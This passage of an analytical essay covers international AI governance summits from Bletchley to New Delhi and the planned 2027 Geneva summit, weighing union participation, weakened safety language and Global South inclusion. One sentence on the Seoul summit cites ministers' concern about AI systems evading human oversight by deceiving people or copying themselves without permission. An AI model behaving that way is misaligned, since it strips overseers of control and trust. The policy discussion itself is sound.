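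In their closing statement, governments recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, training and education, and mentioned working conditions and dialogue with unions (French text from the Gendarmerie nationale). More than 70 employers also signed the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). They promised to involve workers' representatives in decisions about adopting AI, "including through collective bargaining", the remedy the TUC favoured in 2023. They also promised to protect staff from the misuse of digital surveillance and to require their AI suppliers to respect labor standards, including living wages for the people who prepare data.

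The pledge is voluntary, and the companies assess themselves. A working group was to propose indicators by September 2025 so that the signatories could present their collective results at the 2026 G7 summit. In UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), Hoffman welcomed the pledge as "not a replacement for regulation, but a complement". The CGT's contribution had warned that observatories, company promises and non-binding charters would not be enough, and asked governments to start work on a binding ILO convention, but the summit produced observatories and a non-binding charter. At a ministry conference to mark the summit's anniversary, another French confederation was still asking for concrete action, and Force Ouvrière's *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France* is subtitled "enfin des actes ?" ("action at last?").

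### Whether the wider summit diluted safety

The governments' language on safety did get weaker between the two summits.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests from outside government | 27 organisations | More than 1,000 people |
| Unions | None listed | One leader on the main stage, others mostly at side events |
| Main texts | A leaders' declaration and a ministers' statement | One statement |
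| Safety content | Names severe risks and plans work on thresholds for them | A short passage on trust and safety |
| New company promises | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul AI Business Pledge | Pledge on AI at work |

In Seoul, ministers named the capabilities that worried them most: an AI system helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and the integrity of information. Some of the work continued, and more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

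The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on the day. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The US government gave no formal reason, but Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The two governments' positions were nearly opposite, and neither blamed the presence of unions or campaigners for its refusal.

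Complaints that the summits were losing their focus began before Paris. In *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint that extra topics had taken away what made the series distinctive, although it judged Seoul a success overall. South Korea's presidential office defended the extra topics as a way to give balanced attention to AI's risks and benefits. After Paris, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the same phrase that unions and campaigners had used about Bletchley for leaving them out. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), Alanoca and Okolo saw "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation". Okolo had attended Bletchley as a guest and criticised it as too narrow, so this was not a complaint that Paris had let in too many people.

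The timing makes it hard to blame the summit's guests for the weaker focus on safety in Paris. In May 2024 French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. Macron was then describing AI as a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and CSIS expected safety to become part of governance. On the first day of the summit, he called for a strategy to make up for France and Europe's slow start in AI investment. France's industrial aims had therefore shaped the agenda long before the summit opened, and before the American election.

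Alanoca and Okolo give more weight to the US government's role, citing the "deregulatory fever" of Donald Trump's first 100 days back in office. That would explain why the US, which had endorsed all three Seoul texts, turned down a milder one in Paris. But Trump had returned to office only three weeks before the Paris summit, too late to set its agenda.

The unions' demands also count against the charge. The CGT wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and independent bodies with the power to inspect AI systems and impose sanctions. The ETUC wanted to break up the largest technology companies. Meeting these demands would have meant tighter control of AI developers, and in any case the unions were not parties to the governments' text.

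A broader summit can make it harder to focus on safety. Five topics leave ministers less time for each, and a statement that 60 countries can sign has to avoid more objections than one for 28. But these problems come from the number of subjects and governments, which a host can limit while still inviting a union. Seoul had already added subjects while shortening the guest list.

### The case for a small core group

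Velasco and colleagues offer the most careful argument for keeping part of the summit small. They wrote their memo before Paris but didn't post it as a preprint until January 2026. The 30 authors include Bengio, researchers from Oxford and Chinese institutes, and two Google DeepMind employees, and not all of them endorse every recommendation. They argue that the UN, the G20 and the OECD already discuss AI in general, but that no forum besides the summits is devoted to the most capable systems. They think a smaller group is more likely to reach concrete agreements about those systems, and fear that a wide agenda would draw the summits into disputes over issues such as how to govern social media.

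The memo proposes splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulatory frameworks. On that basis the memo suggests 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only governments could be members. In Track 2, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with an agenda set by the host.

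Track 1 would hold most of the power. Its governments would set their own agenda, choose future hosts and provide the steering committee, and the paper recommends concentrating political declarations there. It says civil society brings "essential perspectives", but the only outsiders it places in Track 1 are the companies.

The memo's argument for a small group doesn't require excluding unions and rights groups as observers. A small group reaches agreement faster because fewer governments have to consent, and observers' consent isn't needed. If Google DeepMind can observe without slowing the talks, so can the ITUC or a rights group. The memo justifies the companies' presence by their role in developing advanced AI. That is a good reason to include them, but the same test of expertise kept unions out of Bletchley. None of the suggested criteria concerns who bears the risks. The memo also warns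 that steering committees fail when their non-governmental members are "merely token participants", and Track 2 could easily produce the same result on a larger scale.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments give some idea of what a small group can achieve. The UK government announced that Britain and South Korea had secured the same promises from 16 companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Velasco and colleagues reasonably count the commitments among the summits' early successes. But the promises were voluntary, so keeping the group small did not produce binding terms.

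The commitments also came out of a summit that had added innovation and inclusivity to its agenda. The extra topics did not stop two governments from reaching a separate agreement with the leading developers, and inviting a few more participants would not necessarily have stopped them either.

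## How much say did the Global South get, and did New Delhi change who was heard?

India is the only one of the 16 members in the core group proposed by Velasco and colleagues that clearly belongs to the Global South. More Global South countries took part at Bletchley, where Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all joined the declaration, according to the list the UK government published with the text. Chile joined too, and although it is a high-income country, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts it as part of the "Global Majority". China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed, although people disagree about whether they belong in the group.

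### Which governments came back

These governments signed the same text as the United States, and it slightly reflects their interests. The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build up their AI capacity and "address the development gap".

No government from the Global South took part in the second-day meeting on testing new models before release, which Sunak chaired. Ministers from all 28 countries could attend the day's other meeting, chaired by Donelan. Clifford told MPs that Sunak's meeting was always going to be a "like-mindeds-only" session, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States,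 the European Union and the leading AI developers.

Clifford gave two reasons. One was about jurisdiction. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and western companies did not serve customers inside it, so the two sides had little to agree on. That explains China's absence but not India's or Brazil's, since people in both countries were already using ChatGPT. A country also did not need a leading developer of its own to be included, since only three of the ten (the United States, Britain and France) were home to a company on the list.

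His other reason was "long-standing security co-operation". This is more convincing, because the tests would check, for example, whether models could help with biological attacks, and governments share such findings only with partners they trust. But it meant that the Global South had no part in the only session where developers agreed to take any action.

The ministers' meeting did allow all 28 governments to nominate experts to the panel behind the summits' scientific report. Clifford said this would let every country "participate in an equal way". A place on the panel gives a country modest influence over the agenda, since the report was meant to inform the next summit.

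The division became more formal in Seoul. The leaders' declaration, republished by the Australian Government, came from the ten countries and the European Union that had taken part in the closed session at Bletchley. The next day, ministers from a larger group endorsed a second statement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That group included all of the seven Global South governments from Bletchley except Brazil.

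India had a much bigger role at the Paris summit, which it co-chaired. An Indian official, Abhishek Singh, also led the working group on AI governance with a French diplomat, Henri Verdier. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group brought together 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. Okolo and Raji see a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" at the British, Korean and French summits, which is fair to the first two but too harsh on Paris.

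More broadly, they argue that developing countries should help create agreements instead of signing what others have drafted. Researchers and campaigners often make this complaint on behalf of the Global South, but its governments have made it much less often in public, perhaps because those invited valued their places.

The closest thing to an official complaint from Bletchley is a secondhand account from Clifford, who told the MPs that the gap between what he called AI makers and AI takers "came up a lot". Only a few companies, in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the most powerful models, and participants asked where that left the Global South. He didn't name the governments that had raised it. In Paris the signatories, India among them, expressed much the same worry in more diplomatic language when they warned against "market concentration", as The Brussels Times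 reported.

African governments have put more effort into meetings of their own. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted a summit in Kigali for more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. It produced a proposal for a $60 billion fund and an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. Only three African governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Kigali summit shows that far more of them wanted a part in governing AI, though it was not a protest against the other summits.

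### What the UN's count measures

The best-known figures on exclusion come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body, a group of experts set up by the UN, looked at which countries were party to seven international AI initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
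- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none.

The first figure could not have been higher than seven, because one of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers and only the G7 countries could be party to it. But this cap makes little difference. In the report, two countries outside the G7 were party to six of the seven initiatives, so the one they lack must be the G7 statement. Without that statement in the sample, nine countries would be party to all the remaining initiatives. The 118 would not change, because every G7 country is also party to the other initiatives.

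The larger figure is therefore the more informative one, and it is very uneven by region.

| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The choice of initiatives calls for some caution. The advisory body's report calls the seven only "prominent" and describes them as a sample, though Chesterman (2026), who was the body's principal researcher, calls them the "most important" in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. The sample leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which covers nearly every country.

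The count is also weak evidence against the summits themselves. Only six African countries were party to anything on the list, and three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had signed at Bletchley. Removing the two summit texts from the sample could not lower the figure of 118 and would probably raise it. The summits were selective, but less so than the G7 or the G20.

The count also doesn't measure influence. A government that signed a finished text counts the same as one that wrote it, so the figures don't show whether Kenya or the Philippines changed any of the wording at Bletchley. The figures also end before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

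The advisory body thought selectivity "understandable" in the early days of AI governance, when governments were still experimenting, but objected that small groups could defeat their own purposes. AI crosses borders, and a limit on dangerous systems would be enforceable only if countries everywhere accepted it. This is a serious answer to the case for a small core group. The body was hardly neutral, since it was recommending new UN forums, but that does not weaken the argument. A small group's agreement does not cover the countries it leaves out, and according to slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the 118 include nine of the top 60 AI nations.

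It also argued that the narrow membership had affected what the initiatives discussed. The neglected subjects it listed included access to computing power, training data and help for countries to build their own AI capacity.

### What India promised, and who got to speak

India took up some of those subjects when it hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration has seven areas for action, which the organisers called "chakras". The first is democratising AI resources, and others cover science, social empowerment and "secure and trusted AI". The guiding principle was "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". The organisers' summary, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), says countries must share AI's benefits equitably and respect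 national sovereignty.

The organisers could point to real results. New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), a number that matches the UN's figure only by coincidence. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia.

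Reports differ on the number of signatories, and The Pioneer's headline conflicts with the figure of 88 in its own article. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the explanation of India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that the 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations. The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). This brought the total to 89 countries and two organisations.

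That is more than three times as many countries as signed at Bletchley. The signatories included Indonesia, the Philippines and Brazil, which had been absent from the Seoul statement. African signatories included Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal and Tanzania; of these, only Rwanda had been at Bletchley.

Alanoca and Okolo give 600,000 recorded participants, which is compatible with the Indian government's figure of more than 500,000, cited in Vajiram and Ravi's *Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), an exam-preparation guide. A third number, 250,946, is the number of students who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, not the number of visitors. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reported that the pledges set a Guinness World Record.

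Even the larger figures are a poor basis for comparison with earlier summits. The 150 representatives at Bletchley and the thousand or so guests in Paris were invited to a conference. New Delhi's total covers a week-long public event held alongside an AI expo, and it may count people who came on several days more than once. It shows that many people were interested in AI and able to attend, but not how many could speak to a minister.

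Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the summit's open registration. But according to Alanoca and Okolo, she complained that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She also complained that civil society organisations had no part in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, alongside Karen Hao, who wrote a critical book about OpenAI. Alanoca and Okolo also criticise the organisers for giving this panel the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

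The clash of dates probably harmed individuals more than governments, since China and Indonesia, where many people celebrate one or the other, both endorsed the declaration. The complaint about the fourth day is more serious, because that was when the most powerful people in the industry were there to question. Alanoca and Okolo cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who played down AI's energy use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy "to train a human". They argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when critics are not in the room.

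They also cite an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. It found that despite the talk of democratising AI, the sessions left little space for questions about who holds power over the technology, who shares in its profits and who answers for its harms. Okolo's criticism carries some weight because she had no obvious wish to see the summit fail. She and Raji had treated India's hosting as a hopeful sign for the Global South.

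None of the declaration's seven areas is specifically about workers. The closest is "human capital development", a phrase that suggests training people for AI more than letting them bargain over it. Alanoca and Okolo discuss civil society and companies but not unions.

The organisers and their critics partly meant different things by inclusion. For the Indian government, it mainly meant that more countries should have access to AI and a place in discussions about it. This is a reasonable aim, and the government of a country with few data centres may well care more about computing power than about which campaigners spoke on the main stage. The critics wanted a say for people who would hold governments and companies to account, in India as much as anywhere. The New Delhi summit did a good deal for the first kind of inclusion but not much for the second, beyond letting such people attend.

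The declaration was weak. It is non-binding, and it came out late on Saturday, when most people had expected it on Friday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse had to avoid most of what they disagree about. The Global South gained a host who could choose the subjects and many more signatures, but the document they signed requires very little of the companies or countries that build AI.

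Some of the people who felt shut out met elsewhere. Alanoca and Okolo list several gatherings outside the main programme, including a Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect, and say such events have become better organised as the official summits have narrowed. These gatherings serve much the same purpose as the AI Fringe did in 2023, and their participants have the same difficulty getting their views into the governments' text.

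### The UN dialogue and the plans for Geneva

The UN now has a forum that every state can join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which argues for a system centred on the UN, notes that General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Governments had already agreed that the panel should have "balanced geographic representation". At Bletchley, by contrast, only the 28 countries present could nominate experts.

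The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries came, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), so most of the 118 countries in the advisory body's count must have had someone there. None of the four summits drew people from nearly as many countries.

Opening a meeting to every state does not guarantee anything for civil society, however. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process and said the UN should set an example in its own practices (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). This suggests that these governments thought the UN's practices fell short.

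The UN's broad reach may also leave it with less influence. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed new AI institutions at the UN in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He also points out that a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A country with an equal voice in the dialogue can still have no say in those decisions.

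The next summit in the original series will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Rösti has said that Switzerland wants to use it to press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction and chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry it out, with almost 6 million francs for organising the summit. A month later Rösti was confident of success despite a "rather small" budget, Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported in German.

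The budget matters because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and many visitors from the Global South will need visas. Alanoca and Okolo want the hosts to support people who could not otherwise attend and to involve civil society organisations in designing the agenda. They warn that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, which the UN telecommunications agency holds in Geneva each year, came from technology companies. The hosts could still offer travel grants late in the preparations, but civil society would have to be involved earlier to help design the agenda, and the Swiss government had fixed the summit's direction ten months before it was due to open.
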